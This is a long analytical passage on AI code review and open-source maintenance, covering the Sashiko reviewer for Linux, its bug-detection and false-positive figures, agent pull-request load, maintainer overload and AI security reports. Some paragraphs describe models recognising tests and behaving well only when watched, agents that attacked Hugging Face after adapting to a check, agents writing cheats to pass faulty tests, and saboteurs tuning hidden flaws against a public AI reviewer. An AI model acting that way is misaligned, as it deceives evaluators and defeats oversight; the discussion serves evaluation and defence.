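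A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test. Staged temptations often contain unlikely coincidences, such as an unguarded monitoring system right next to the assigned work. A model that noticed this might behave well only because it expected someone to check. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had similarly adapted their behaviour to a check they wrongly believed OpenAI was running. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, if it treats an obviously artificial situation as a puzzle in which breaking the rules is acceptable.

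Researchers can read a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the reasoning may leave out what influenced the model. They can also make the test more like ordinary work, as MacDiarmid and colleagues did by having their model work on the code for their own study. Sun and colleagues used C and C++ tasks that look even more ordinary, since the model only has to fill in a missing piece of code, but GLM 5.3's reasoning still mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of attempts.

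## Tests of AI systems as reviewers

Flawed code does harm only if it gets past review, and AI systems now do some of the reviewing. Linux developers have publicly measured and argued about one of these systems, Sashiko, which Google kernel developer Roman Gushchin announced on 17 March 2026. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, wrote that Google pays for the computing, while the code is open source and belongs to the Linux Foundation. Eight months later, Gushchin and Brewer (2026), in *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system*, argued that reviewing code, more than writing it, has always limited how fast large open-source projects develop. If so, a good AI reviewer could matter more to Linux than a good coding agent.

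### How Sashiko handles a patch

Suppose the engineer with the wireless driver emails her power-saving patch to a kernel mailing list. Sashiko monitors the lists and picks it up. It then sends a language model the patch, along with related earlier changes and the contents of relevant files. The Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the project's documentation, describes seven separate checks:

1. Is the change a sound idea, and could it break programs that rely on the kernel?
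2. Does the code do what the description claims, with nothing missing and no undisclosed side effects?
3. Does the logic work at each step, including when something fails?
4. Does the code release memory and other resources properly, and never use them afterwards?
5. Can two parts of the kernel running at the same time interfere with each other?
6. Could an attacker exploit the code, for example by making it read memory it shouldn't?
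7. If the patch concerns a driver, does it communicate with the hardware correctly?

Four more stages turn the results into a report. Sashiko merges duplicate concerns, then compares them with the concerns it has dismissed and keeps those that pass a check against the code. It tries to verify what remains, filters out false positives and estimates how severe each problem is. Finally, it writes an email in the usual kernel style, with comments beside the lines they refer to.

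The model also gets guidance on particular subsystems, based on prompts by the kernel developer Chris Mason. Gushchin thinks this guidance works well as a short list of things that are hard to learn from the code, and that long documentation might make reviews worse. In March, some subsystems had good guidance and others had little. In May, Kicinski wrote that he hoped to give AI reviewers the networking documentation instead of maintaining separate prompts, though he first had to update the documentation.

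At launch, developers could read the reviews only on a website. Gushchin planned to let each subsystem opt in to emailed reviews and choose whether they went to the author alone, to maintainers or to the whole mailing list.

In March, Sashiko did not compile or run the patched kernel. In a discussion started by irogers, another developer wrote that the most helpful reviewer would build the program before and after the change and try to trigger the suspected bug. Without such a test, someone has to check Sashiko's argument that the code is wrong, which takes much more work than checking a reproducer (code that triggers the bug).

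### What the 53% test measured

Gushchin tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that kernel developers had accepted into Linux and later fixed. He identified them from the "Fixes" line, where a developer repairing a bug names the change that caused it, and he did not filter out difficult cases. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs. A couple of months earlier it had found a little over 30%, and Gushchin attributed the improvement to better models, review procedures and guidance. He didn't expect it ever to reach 100%, because some bugs, such as performance problems, are very hard or impossible to spot by reading code.

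In a sample of 1,000 bugs, random variation would move the result by only about three percentage points either way, but the choice of bugs matters more. Human reviewers had missed all of them, and the Linux Foundation's documentation concludes that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level.

The human score of zero doesn't support that conclusion, because the test contained only bugs that people had missed. Sashiko would also score zero on a test made up only of bugs that it missed and people caught.

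Suppose human reviewers catch 800 of the 1,000 bugs in a set of submitted patches. At the rate Gushchin measured, Sashiko would catch 106 of the 200 they missed. The test did not measure how many of the other 800 Sashiko would catch. If it caught 300 of them, it would find 406 bugs in total, about half as many as the human reviewers, but if it caught 780, it would find 886, more than they did.

But Gushchin's measurement is the one a project needs when deciding whether to add Sashiko to human review. In the same example, adding it would cut missed bugs from 200 to 94 if developers acted correctly on every true report.

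Human reviewers might become less careful once they had Sashiko's help. But if Sashiko also caught 53% of the extra bugs they let through, they would have to miss more than twice as many bugs as before to cancel out the benefit. That is a fairly strong argument for using Sashiko against accidental bugs.

The 53% figure could still be too high. Gushchin was testing his own team's system, and if the team had adjusted its prompts while looking at similar bugs, the system would do better on the test than on new patches. The list also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet, which may be harder to find for AI systems as well as for people.

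### How many of the comments are wrong

False positives are harder to measure because the tester needs patches known to be correct. Gushchin asked for a vetted set of perfect patches, but Stoakes, the memory-management maintainer, doubted the kernel had any and said his own certainly weren't perfect. Gushchin therefore based his first estimate on reading some of the reviews by hand. He found that they were rarely "dead wrong" but sometimes focused too much on trivial points. The documentation gives a false positive rate "well within 20% range" and describes most false positives as a grey zone.

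Maintainers' impressions were mixed. In March, Stoakes thought Sashiko got "quite a bit wrong" and produced much more noise than Mason's prompts did with Claude, but he also set about fixing bugs it had found in his own patches. He expected it to improve quickly, but wanted fewer false positives before it started sending email. In the May thread *Stop false review statements*, a developer complained of Sashiko's many false positives and misleading comments, and objected to AI systems offering Reviewed-by lines, arguing that a tool cannot state an opinion. Another participant replied that no written rule forbade this. In July, another argument over Sashiko led Torvalds to declare that Linux was not an anti-AI project (Ferreira, 2026, *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*).

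These judgements differ partly because people count different things. As Stoakes pointed out, Andrew Morton's hit rate of about 60% referred to whole reviews rather than to individual comments. Suppose each review contains four comments, each equally likely to be true and independent of the others. For 60% of reviews to contain at least one true comment, only about 20% of the comments need to be true. Such a reviewer would please a maintainer who values the bugs found but annoy one who has to answer every comment. According to LinuxBot in *The role of LLMs in patch review*, Morton proposed making patch authors respond to Sashiko's feedback, so the number of wrong comments mattered a great deal.

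A much worse figure came in July from Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of Linux that lets users run small checked programs inside the kernel. In *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, Starovoitov (2026) complained about people who took a bug report from an AI system, had AI write a patch and sent it in without much thought. He said three in four of these patches were wrong. This figure measures something different from the earlier one, and it may reflect the people who send the patches as much as the systems they use, because someone who checked the report first would have discarded many of the bad patches.

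An AI reviewer can raise few false alarms and still miss most bugs. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, looked up the results of ReviewBench, GitHub's benchmark for AI reviewers, on 11 October. The top-ranked entry, a version of GitHub's Copilot, found only 26% of the confirmed problems in the test, though 87.8% of the problems it reported were real. These results are newer than Gushchin's, but they can't be used to tell whether Copilot is worse than Sashiko, because the two were tested on different bugs.

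Besides wasting time, a convincing false positive might persuade a developer to "fix" correct code. In *False positive identification rate*, part of an LWN discussion, Paf (2026) defended Gushchin's test as a check against real bugs. A reader called iabervon replied that Sashiko would make the code worse if it caught half the bugs but its other comments led developers to add twice as many. Paf thought the worry overblown and had never seen Sashiko firmly recommend a fix that turned out to be wrong.

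Another developer, calvinowens (2026), had a mixed experience with Sashiko. He admits in *Neat* that it correctly identified a bug he should have caught himself, but it also proposed confusing solutions, and he let them confuse him. Gushchin's test doesn't measure how often this matters, because it stops once Sashiko has found the bug. Measuring that would require following patches after review and counting the bugs that developers introduced in response to AI comments.

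### Old bugs in new reviews

Some true comments are unwelcome because they concern bugs the contributor didn't create. Sashiko reads the code around a patch, so it may find an old bug there and report it to someone who only changed a nearby line.

Brian Exelbierd tried to measure how often reviews discuss code outside the patch. He collected 406 sets of memory-management patches and a sample of 500 from the main kernel list. Among the memory-management reviews, 252 reported problems, and he could analyse the full text of 204. LWN's *Exelbierd* summarises his main finding, that most reviews did not discuss code outside the patch but those that did often contained several such comments.

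He may have undercounted old bugs. In *does this undercount "complains about existing problem" ?*, pm215 (2026) pointed out that he had searched for phrases such as "pre-existing", which would miss any old bug that Sashiko did not label as old. The same reader linked to a review that reported only old problems, and thought the search would have missed it.

In April, Gushchin was working on a way to keep reports of these bugs out of patch reviews. Sashiko would put them in a database, remove duplicates and sort them by source file for the maintainers. He worried that many of the bugs would then never be fixed, since contributors were more likely to fix an old bug if someone raised it while they were working on the code.

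InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a change to Anthropic's coding agent that went through more than fifty rounds of AI review overnight, with most of the reviewer's effort spent on existing code. A company can choose to spend a night fixing its own old bugs, but a volunteer who has sent a small patch may give up if the review keeps raising problems in code they didn't change.

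### Variation, cost and missing information

According to its documentation, Sashiko may find a bug in a patch on one run and miss it, or find a different one, on the next. Running it twice might therefore help, but the 53% figure isn't enough to calculate by how much. If the two runs were fully independent, together they would find 78% of the bugs, but the real gain is presumably smaller.

Variation also affects contributors. An author who fixes everything in the first report may then get new comments on lines she hasn't touched, and can't easily tell whether her revision caused them.

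Large patches are presumably harder for Sashiko because the model has more code to keep track of and the changes can interact in more ways. Code that controls hardware is difficult for another reason, which is that a reviewer may need the manufacturer's documents to check it. A reviewer can see from the code that a driver uses memory wrongly, but not whether the driver sends the right value to a wireless chip. Without the documents, a better model may only guess more accurately. Human reviewers have the same problem, though an engineer at the chip's manufacturer can look up the answer.

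Reading so much code is expensive. Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch "Sashiko" For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reproduces the record of one review in which the model read 1,795,946 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and produced 2,506. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million input tokens, this review would cost about $3.60, and reviewing 15,000 patches, roughly the number in a recent Linux release, would cost about $54,000. The real total would depend on the length of the patches and how many revisions contributors sent.

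That is cheap compared with paying engineers to do the same reading, but most volunteer projects can't afford it, and Linux depends on companies to pay for it. When the developer Krzysztof Kozlowski complained in May that Sashiko was a closed-source tool, Gushchin replied that its code is open and that it can use open models. The public service used Gemini, a closed model, because Gushchin thought open models weren't as good.

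AI review also takes human time. In an April exchange about a network driver, Kicinski (2026), in *net/mlx5e*, thanked a developer for "reviewing the review" and said how much maintainer time this takes. Mark Bloch replied that his team now had three internal AI tools checking each commit before it reached the mailing list, which he called manageable for the moment. These internal checks move some of the work from maintainers to the company that wants the code accepted, which seems fair, since the company also benefits.

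### Several models on each patch

The networking maintainers run their own copy of Sashiko. In April 2026, Kharat asked them how contributors could check patches before posting (*Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?*, 2026). Kicinski replied that Google's Sashiko used Gemini and the networking one used Claude, and that "they find different things". He wrote that people would ideally run Sashiko on all three major models and combine the results in another pass, but the networking developers couldn't afford to do that at the time.

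In an 18 August message quoted by davidgerard, Kicinski described the maintainers as "completely overwhelmed" and thanked Meta for the budget and access to run several leading models on every patch. Kicinski wrote that using several models "eliminates some hallucinations", meaning problems that a model has made up.

In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) took this to mean the developers were using Meta's own models. The quoted passage doesn't support that, because it thanks Meta for budget and access without naming any model.

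The benefit of using several models depends on how developers combine their results. Suppose each of three models catches 53% of bugs and raises a particular kind of false alarm on 20% of patches, and their errors are independent. The false alarm rate is invented, and assuming independence is too optimistic, since models tend to share mistakes.

| What the combined review reports | Bugs caught | Patches with that false alarm |
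|---|---|---|
| What one model finds | 53% | 20% |
| Anything that any of the three finds | 90% | 49% |
| Only what at least two find | 54% | 10% |

Reporting every issue that any model flags catches far more bugs but also produces far more false alarms. Requiring two models to agree halves the false alarms but catches hardly any more bugs than one model would. If the models find different bugs, requiring agreement would lose most of the benefit of using several.

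Kicinski's proposed extra pass could do better than either rule if it checked each claim against the code instead of counting votes. He claimed only that using several models removes some hallucinations. This is plausible, but he was reporting an observation and had not measured it. A useful test would give one model and the full set the same patches, then report both the bugs they caught and the false positives. It would also vary the prompts, because the networking review system and Google's both used Mason's in the spring, and different models could still miss something those prompts didn't cover.

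### Flaws that someone has hidden

Gushchin's test relies on Fixes lines, which record that a change caused a problem, and nearly all such problems are presumably honest mistakes. The 53% is therefore a poor guide to how much sabotage Sashiko would catch, because saboteurs can choose which flaws to introduce.

Saboteurs can test flaws on Sashiko before submitting them, because its code and prompts are public and anyone can pay to use the same models. Suppose a saboteur thinks of five different flaws, and Sashiko has an independent 53% chance of catching each. The chance that it catches all five is only about 4%, so the saboteur would very probably have at least one to submit. Sashiko's results vary between runs, though, so it might catch a flaw in review that it missed in the saboteur's test. Reviewing with several models also makes sabotage harder, because a flaw would have to get past all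 of them.

Some of Sashiko's checks suit the known cases of sabotage. In the Minnesota experiment, part of the danger was in code that the patch did not touch, and Sashiko reads surrounding code. It also looks for side effects missing from the commit message (the author's explanation of the change), which is close to what a reviewer of a disguised patch needs to do. But a reviewer that relies on the commit message can be misled by it. A stricter procedure would have one model describe what the code does without seeing the message, then compare that description with the message. The xz backdoor would have been harder for any patch reviewer to catch, because part of it was only in the packaged release.

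An AI reviewer can stop sabotage without recognising it as malicious. If it reports a planted flaw as an ordinary bug and the maintainer insists on a fix, the attack fails. A system that tried to identify saboteurs, by contrast, would mostly accuse innocent people. If one patch in 10,000 were malicious and the system wrongly flagged 1% of honest patches as sabotage, it would make about 100 false accusations for every malicious patch it reviewed.

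The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments approved only one of 172 cheats, which gives some reason for optimism. But the agents that wrote the cheats were trying to satisfy a faulty test and had not set out to hide anything from a reviewer. A fair test of whether a reviewer can catch sabotage would use flaws that skilled people had disguised after studying the reviewer, mixed with harmless patches that looked just as suspicious. Without the harmless patches, a reviewer that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

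What the AI reviewer is allowed to do matters as much as its detection rate. If maintainers use documentation to guide the reviewer, as Kicinski hoped to, a patch to the documentation can change what the reviewer looks for, so maintainers would need to read such patches as carefully as code. In his August message, as quoted in the conversation that davidgerard started, Kicinski also suggested giving AI systems more of the routine work, such as editing commit messages and "maybe" applying patches that already had Reviewed-by lines from trusted people.

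The participant objected that the xz backdoor had shown the danger of trusting people just because they are known. Under Kicinski's suggestion, a trusted person would still have to approve each patch. But applying patches by hand gives a maintainer one more chance to notice something odd, and an AI system that can apply patches is a more valuable target for prompt injection than one that can only comment on them.

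## Review load in working projects

An AI reviewer can read every patch that reaches a mailing list, but people still decide what to accept, and their time is limited. Suppose a project receives 100 changes a week, each takes half an hour to review, and the reviewers have 60 hours a week between them. They can keep up, since the reviews take 50 hours. If submissions rise by half, to 150 a week, the reviewers can still handle only 120, so the backlog grows by 30 a week. After ten weeks, 300 changes are waiting, and a new one at the end of the queue will wait two and a half weeks.

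Delays get worse well before submissions exceed review capacity, because changes arrive unevenly. If reviewers can handle *c* changes a week and *s* arrive, the average time from submission to decision is 1/(*c* − *s*) weeks in the simplest queue model, where arrivals and review times are random. With *c* at 120, a rise in *s* from 100 to 115 quadruples the average time. Reviewers can therefore feel overwhelmed after an increase that looks modest in a project's statistics.

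Review load also depends on the kind of change. If the 50 extra changes were obviously bad and took five minutes each to reject, they would add only about four hours of work, and the reviewers would still keep up. A plausible bad change takes much longer to reject, because the reviewer has to understand it before finding out that it's wrong.

Overloaded reviewers can let the queue grow, spend less time on each change (24 minutes instead of 30 in this example), reject changes without reading them, or stop reviewing. Each leaves different traces in a project's records.

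### Pull requests from agents

In June 2026, agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub, according to a GitHub figure cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026). The total is a poor guide to the load on any particular project, because it includes pull requests from agents working on their users' own code as well as those sent to strangers' projects. Calculating the agents' share would also require the number of pull requests that people opened.

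Researchers have looked at smaller samples in more detail. Li and colleagues' AIDev dataset contains 932,791 agent pull requests. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) used a similar method to build a sample from more popular projects for *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* They searched GitHub for traces that four coding agents leave, such as a branch name beginning with "copilot/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author. Their data ended on 1 August 2025, so the agents were much weaker than those of late 2026.

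Developers merged 6,819 of the 9,427 pull requests in the final sample (72%). Only 1,501 of the merged pull requests (22%) had any review comments, and developers accepted about 74% without changing the agent's code.

The 22% may overstate how much people reviewed, because some comments came from bots and agents. The researchers removed these, along with non-English comments, bare acknowledgements, and comments by people outside the sample, leaving 2,735 of the original 9,403.

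A pull request without comments may still have been read carefully. A developer who works with an agent can ask it for corrections before the pull request exists, and then have nothing left to say. Treude and Baltes warn that pull request comments will show less of the review as tools move it into conversations with agents. Studies that rely on those comments would then count reviewed changes as unreviewed.

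The high acceptance rate mostly describes people using agents in projects they already knew. Cynthia and colleagues left out anyone who had not opened a pull request before 2025, and anyone who had worked on agent pull requests in more than one project. Their sample would not have included an account like Kai Gritun's, which sent changes to many projects within two weeks. The researchers also excluded open pull requests, where a backlog would be.

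People sometimes open pull requests just to see what an agent will do, so a rejection doesn't always mean that the agent wrote bad code. In one case, a developer asked Copilot to draft an experimental design, looked at the first output and closed the pull request.

The study found that developers who had contributed less to a project were more likely than its core developers to merge an agent's work without running automated checks. This difference matters for safety because a maintainer who sees few review comments on such a change can't assume that automated checks made up for the limited review.

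### Longer waits and less review

Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring developers' work, reported much larger changes. It used data from 22,000 developers to compare each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use. Median time in review was about 5.4 times as long in the period of highest use (an increase of 441.5%), and pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%.

An overloaded queue would produce roughly this pattern, with some changes waiting longer and others merged unread. But Faros sells a product that companies with such problems might buy, and the comparison can't show that AI caused them. A company's AI use usually rises over time, so the periods compared may also differ in staffing, deadlines or the kind of software being written. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share, it could partly reflect growth in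 the total number of pull requests. Treude and Baltes add that the figure could rise even if people reviewed every change, because Faros calculated it from pull-request records.

Treude and Baltes also reviewed 50 documents about the strain that agents put on pull requests, including company announcements, essays and project policies. A shortage of review capacity was the most common complaint, appearing in 35 of them, and the only one that came up in every type of source. But of the 44 documents that took a position on what to do about pull requests, 15 offered only arguments, eight offered anecdotes and six repeated other people's numbers. Most of the original measurements came from companies with something to sell.

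One exception was the Rust programming language project, which counted 1,281 open pull requests. A count on one date doesn't show whether the backlog is growing, and a large project always has some pull requests open.

Maintainers did not name volume or infrastructure as a problem in any of the nine documents they wrote. All nine covered what contributors and maintainers should expect of each other, and seven covered who is responsible for a change. These documents were mostly policies, which deal with conduct more than statistics. Still, maintainers seem to mind a lack of accountability at least as much as a large number of contributions. The burden of a hundred extra patches depends on whether the people who sent them will answer questions and fix mistakes.

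### Linux's largest releases

Linux has grown quickly since AI tools became common among its contributors. In the spring of 2026, Torvalds suspected that Linux 7.1 was continuing a pattern he had seen in 7.0, with more patches than usual, "probably due to AI tooling" (quoted in LWN, *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc2*, 2026). By November, the merge window for Linux 7.4 had become the largest on record. *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) cites the news site Phoronix, which counted 19,671 commits in that window and 16,267 in the previous one, also a record at the time. The usual number is about 15,000.

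These counts can be compared with one another but not with Corbet's. Phoronix counts more commits in a typical merge window than Corbet counted in all of Linux 6.19, so it must be including commits that he left out, probably those that record merges between trees. Comparing its figure with his would exaggerate the growth.

The number of lines is a worse guide to the review load. About a third of the 7.4 patch consisted of header files for AMD graphics chips, which list the chips' hardware settings, and Torvalds told people to ignore them. A reviewer doesn't read such a list as closely as new memory-management code.

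A more basic problem with either measure is that commits in a merge window are only the changes that maintainers accepted. In the opening example, these are the changes that leave the queue. A 21% rise from one window to the next means that Linux maintainers accepted more patches, either because they had more time or help or because they spent less time on each patch. It doesn't show how many other patches they read and rejected, or how many are still waiting.

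Timing also affects the load. In May, Torvalds complained that trivial and badly timed submissions, some prompted by AI-assisted reviews, were disrupting the test versions of Linux 7.1 (Tech Newsday, *Linus Torvalds pushes back as AI-driven code submissions flood Linux kernel*, 2026). A small correction that would be welcome in a merge window is a nuisance a few weeks before release, because somebody has to check that it doesn't break anything.

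Torvalds also complained about people who used AI to find problems but didn't send fixes. According to Neowin's *Linus Torvalds loses patience with AI-generated code fixes bloating the Linux kernel*, this left the extra work to a few people. By August, he was treating large test versions as normal. TechRadar reports that he called the sixth test version of Linux 7.2 the biggest in years by number of commits, and the seventh was also unusually large.

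Torvalds saw some improvement in the 7.4 merge window. Rudra reports that Torvalds would rather receive AI-related work during the merge window than as late fixes, and that he hoped the larger window meant such fixes were becoming a normal part of development. A larger merge window could therefore be partly good news, if the same work would otherwise have arrived later. Maintainers would spend no fewer hours on the work, but they could plan for it.

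### Lorenzo Stoakes steps back

On 10 November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes gave up several of his roles as a reviewer of Linux memory-management code. These covered the core code, the code that frees memory when a machine runs short, related Rust code and a group of miscellaneous files. Goodtech's *Noyau Linux* describes him as a kernel contributor since 2014, an engineer at the chip designer Arm and the author of a book on Linux memory management.

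A long-time Linux kernel maintainer stopped reviewing patches outside the areas he maintained, blaming the volume of AI-generated patch series. He wrote that he no longer had time for the extra reviewing and wanted to "make my inbox a little more manageable", according to TechPowerUp's *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*. That headline overstates the change, because he remained a maintainer of his own areas.

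Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying of AI slop, meaning careless machine-made submissions, "Nowadays it's pretty much half of what I see, if not more." It also quotes him as saying that the time wasted was already too much and "we're only at the start of this". Goodtech reports that he had seen such patches only occasionally a few months earlier, then every week, then every day. In July, he had warned that a thousand sloppy contributions kill a project when two or three people have to deal with them.

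In a thread on the kernel developers' social network, a poster who appears to be him called using language models "totally fine" but objected to people sending wholly generated patches that they neither understood nor could check. This fits his mixed view of Sashiko in March.

His estimate of half is an impression, and he had argued for strict rules on AI submissions, so he may have noticed bad AI patches more than other bad patches. Some of what he took for AI work may have come from careless people. But Mike Rapoport and David Hildenbrand, two other experienced memory-management developers, were among those who supported him, and Goodtech says several developers confirmed the workload was no longer sustainable. His decision to give up work he had done for years is also better evidence of overload than a complaint alone.

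LWN found that only about 5% of the changes in Linux 7.2 carried the Assisted-by tag. That count and the estimate could easily both be right, because LWN counted only accepted changes. Suppose half the patches Stoakes received were slop, and the project rejected those and accepted the rest. If 5% of the rest were tagged as AI-assisted, LWN's method would give 5%. Reviewers can therefore spend much of their time rejecting bad code that never appears in a count of accepted changes.

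Losing a reviewer can make an existing backlog grow faster. Suppose the 60 hours in the opening example came from six reviewers with ten hours each. If one leaves, the other five can handle only 100 of the 150 changes that arrive each week, so the backlog grows by 50 a week instead of 30. The remaining reviewers then have more reason to leave. A new reviewer could restore the lost hours, but replacing someone who knows the memory-management code well takes years.

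### Floods of security reports

A maintainer can leave a new feature in the queue for a month, but a security report may describe a flaw that attackers can already use. Somebody has to read it soon, even if most such reports turn out to be worthless. People who find flaws usually report them privately, so that attackers don't learn about them before a fix is ready.

In May 2026, kernel developers were receiving many duplicate reports from people running AI scanners, according to Linux Compatible. The reports went to private mailing lists, where people reporting a flaw couldn't see that someone else had already reported it. New kernel documentation told people to report AI-detected flaws in public.

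The case for secrecy is weaker when a widely available tool has found the flaw, since an attacker can run the same tool. Public reporting also saves maintainers time. If 20 people privately report one bug and each report takes half an hour to read and answer, maintainers spend ten hours on it before anyone has fixed it. But a public report also alerts attackers who weren't looking, while vendors who are slow to update are still exposed. For a flaw that took unusual skill or an unreleased model to find, secrecy may still be worth the trouble.

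The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over networks, also received a flood of worthless AI-written security reports, and later a larger number of valid ones. Better reports are welcome, but they don't necessarily reduce the work. Suppose a project receives 20 reports a month, a false one takes an hour to dismiss, and a real one takes 20 hours to confirm, fix, test and announce. If one report in 20 is real, the maintainers spend 39 hours a month on them. If eight are real, they spend 172 hours, though the fixes also make the project much more secure.

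Rejecting all AI-assisted reports would be dangerous. Security researchers found the two PHP flaws of October 2026 in audits that used AI. A ban on such reports would have spared PHP's maintainers some bad ones, but it could also have left the flaws for an attacker to find.

Some of the extra fixes in Linux added to the load but were clearly worth having because they prevented harm. Slashdot's *AI Reviews Bring 'New Normal' to Linux Release Candidates* lists several that went into the seventh test version of 7.2. One removed an eight-year-old memory-management bug that could make the kernel use memory it had already released. Another dealt with silent data loss in Btrfs, a file system. The article doesn't say that AI found these particular bugs, but the fixes came during a period when Torvalds attributed many fixes to AI review.

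### When fixes outpace reports

The most hopeful evidence comes from BPF, a Linux subsystem. Its maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, complained in July about bad patches for AI-reported bugs. On 8 November, Torvalds (2026) reported in *Linux 7.4-rc2* that Starovoitov now claimed BPF fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which Torvalds said "sounds lovely if true". Torvalds thought most other areas had not reached that point, but that the situation might be starting to improve.

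The flood of bug reports in 2026 could plausibly subside, because much of it concerns old bugs, and developers have to fix each of those only once. If AI reviewers find most of the old bugs they can detect, reports should eventually fall to roughly the rate at which people and agents create new bugs.

The relief may not last, however. A new model can find bugs that earlier ones missed, so each major model release could start another wave of reports. If agents write more of the kernel's code, they may also add new bugs faster. Even without these effects, a maintainer can clear a backlog only if they have time left after handling new work.

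BPF may also be unusual in how much its maintainer can do himself. Starovoitov's name is on 40 changes in that one test version, some of them tests. Torvalds was repeating what Starovoitov had told him and gave no figures. Fixes could outpace reports because people worked harder for a while or because reporting slowed down. Several months of counts of both fixes and reports would be more convincing.

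Torvalds also wrote that "various AI fixes" had driven much of the new test version, and that he would stop repeating this because people could take it for granted. The phrase could mean patches that AI wrote, or patches that people wrote for bugs that AI found. Rudra's account of the 7.4 merge window suggests a mixture, since Torvalds mentioned a growing number of patches suggested by AI tools but said they were often rewritten. The difference matters to maintainers because rewriting a patch may take as long as writing one from scratch, although the suggested patch still alerts someone to the bug.

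### Why totals cannot isolate AI's effect

Linux had about 19,700 commits in the 7.4 merge window. If 15,000 would have been normal, about 4,700 were extra. If 5% of all the commits carried the Assisted-by tag, as in Linux 7.2, about 980 were tagged. That would leave about 3,700 of the extra commits unexplained, and perhaps more, because people might have written some of the tagged patches anyway.

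Undisclosed AI use could account for some of the rest. The tag was voluntary in practice, and the guidelines exempted trivial use. According to TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* (2026), a maintainer who cleaned up a generated patch by hand did not have to mention it either. The search method that Cynthia and colleagues used also misses some AI use, because it finds only agents that leave recognisable traces. It would not detect an agent's code that someone had copied into an ordinary branch.

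Other commits may have come from people who fixed bugs that AI had reported. TNW distinguishes this from AI writing code, and expects AI review to produce many small, scattered fixes and a lot of new tests. It saw this pattern in the second test version of Linux 7.3, where tools and tests made up about 20% of the patch. Counting only AI-written patches would miss these fixes, which would not exist without AI, but calling them AI code would be just as misleading.

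Some of the growth may have had little to do with AI. Torvalds thought a minor cause might be that people expected Linux 7.4 to receive long-term support. Vendors use such releases for years, so companies have a reason to get their code in before the deadline. The second test version of 7.4 also contained many one- and two-line edits from Coccinelle, an older tool that makes the same scripted change across many files. These edits dominated the list of changed files, but Torvalds called them "very straightforward".

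Even Torvalds sometimes can't tell whether AI is the reason a Linux release is large. The second test version of 7.3 had 615 commits from 292 contributors by TNW's count, unusually many for that stage. Torvalds wrote that the size might be random, and joked that everyone would blame AI because "it's an easy thing to blame". A month earlier he had seriously offered AI review as an explanation, and he may well have been right, but people who already expect AI to be the cause will see every large release as confirmation.

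Pull request counts can also make the review load look lighter than it is. A project that closes or limits outside pull requests because of AI submissions will receive fewer of them, so its totals may fall when the problem is worst. Treude and Baltes point out that projects that turn off pull requests disappear from samples of new ones. If the hardest-hit projects are the most likely to do this, the samples will understate the load.

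To separate these causes, a project would have to record every submission, including rejected ones, along with how AI was involved, how long people spent on it and what they decided. It could then compare AI-assisted changes with other changes of similar size to the same part of the code. Linux's Assisted-by tag was the start of such a record, but Posch reports that the project stopped requiring the tag in October 2026.

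## How reviewers judge AI-written changes, and whether maintainers keep their understanding

Surveying reviewers can help explain why they spend an hour on one AI-written change and quickly close another, which counts of submissions can't do. For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) invited people from GitHub projects that receive pull requests from agents, contributors to Apache and other established projects, and LinkedIn users. They got usable answers from 239 people in 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

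Most respondents did not reject AI-written code outright, but they set conditions. Before starting a detailed review, 66.5% wanted the automated tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% applied the same criteria regardless of who wrote the change. The most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague description that read as if AI had written it (64.9%). About half also put off changes that lacked tests, or very large changes that the contributor had not split up.

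Rahman and colleagues found that passing the tests was often not enough for respondents to accept a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does. If the tests passed, 52.3% would probably accept a person's refactor without further explanation, but only 19.7% would accept an AI-written one. For security-sensitive code, the figures were 8.4% and 5.4%. The gaps between human and AI-written refactors may exaggerate the effect of authorship, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned explanation by a human.

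Respondents were willing to give newcomers a chance. If they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI-written work and would not stay, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood the work before reviewing it. The factors most often rated highly influential were a professional response to initial feedback (82.4%) and evidence of testing (81.2%). Only 23.4% gave much weight to an active GitHub profile, which seems sensible now that an account like Kai Gritun's can build one in two weeks.

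### Why tests count for less

A second paper by the same team, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), compares how respondents said they would treat human and AI-written pull requests:

| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust that the code is correct | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are the usual reason to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
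| Reasoning through the critical cases is the usual reason to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Would block a change if part of it remained uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Would stop reviewing if nobody clearly owned the change | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents ran or inspected tests more often for AI-written code than for human-written code, but were less willing to rely on those tests when deciding whether to approve it. This makes sense if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, since it may have made the same mistake in both. Still, about a third of respondents trusted AI-written changes at least as much as human-written ones.

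The two papers report the same numbers of respondents, countries and excluded answers. They appear to use the same survey, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### What 3,100 documents can add

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, studied 3,100 existing documents written by practitioners, made up of 1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 web articles. An AI system picked out and labelled claims in the documents, and the researchers used those claims to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

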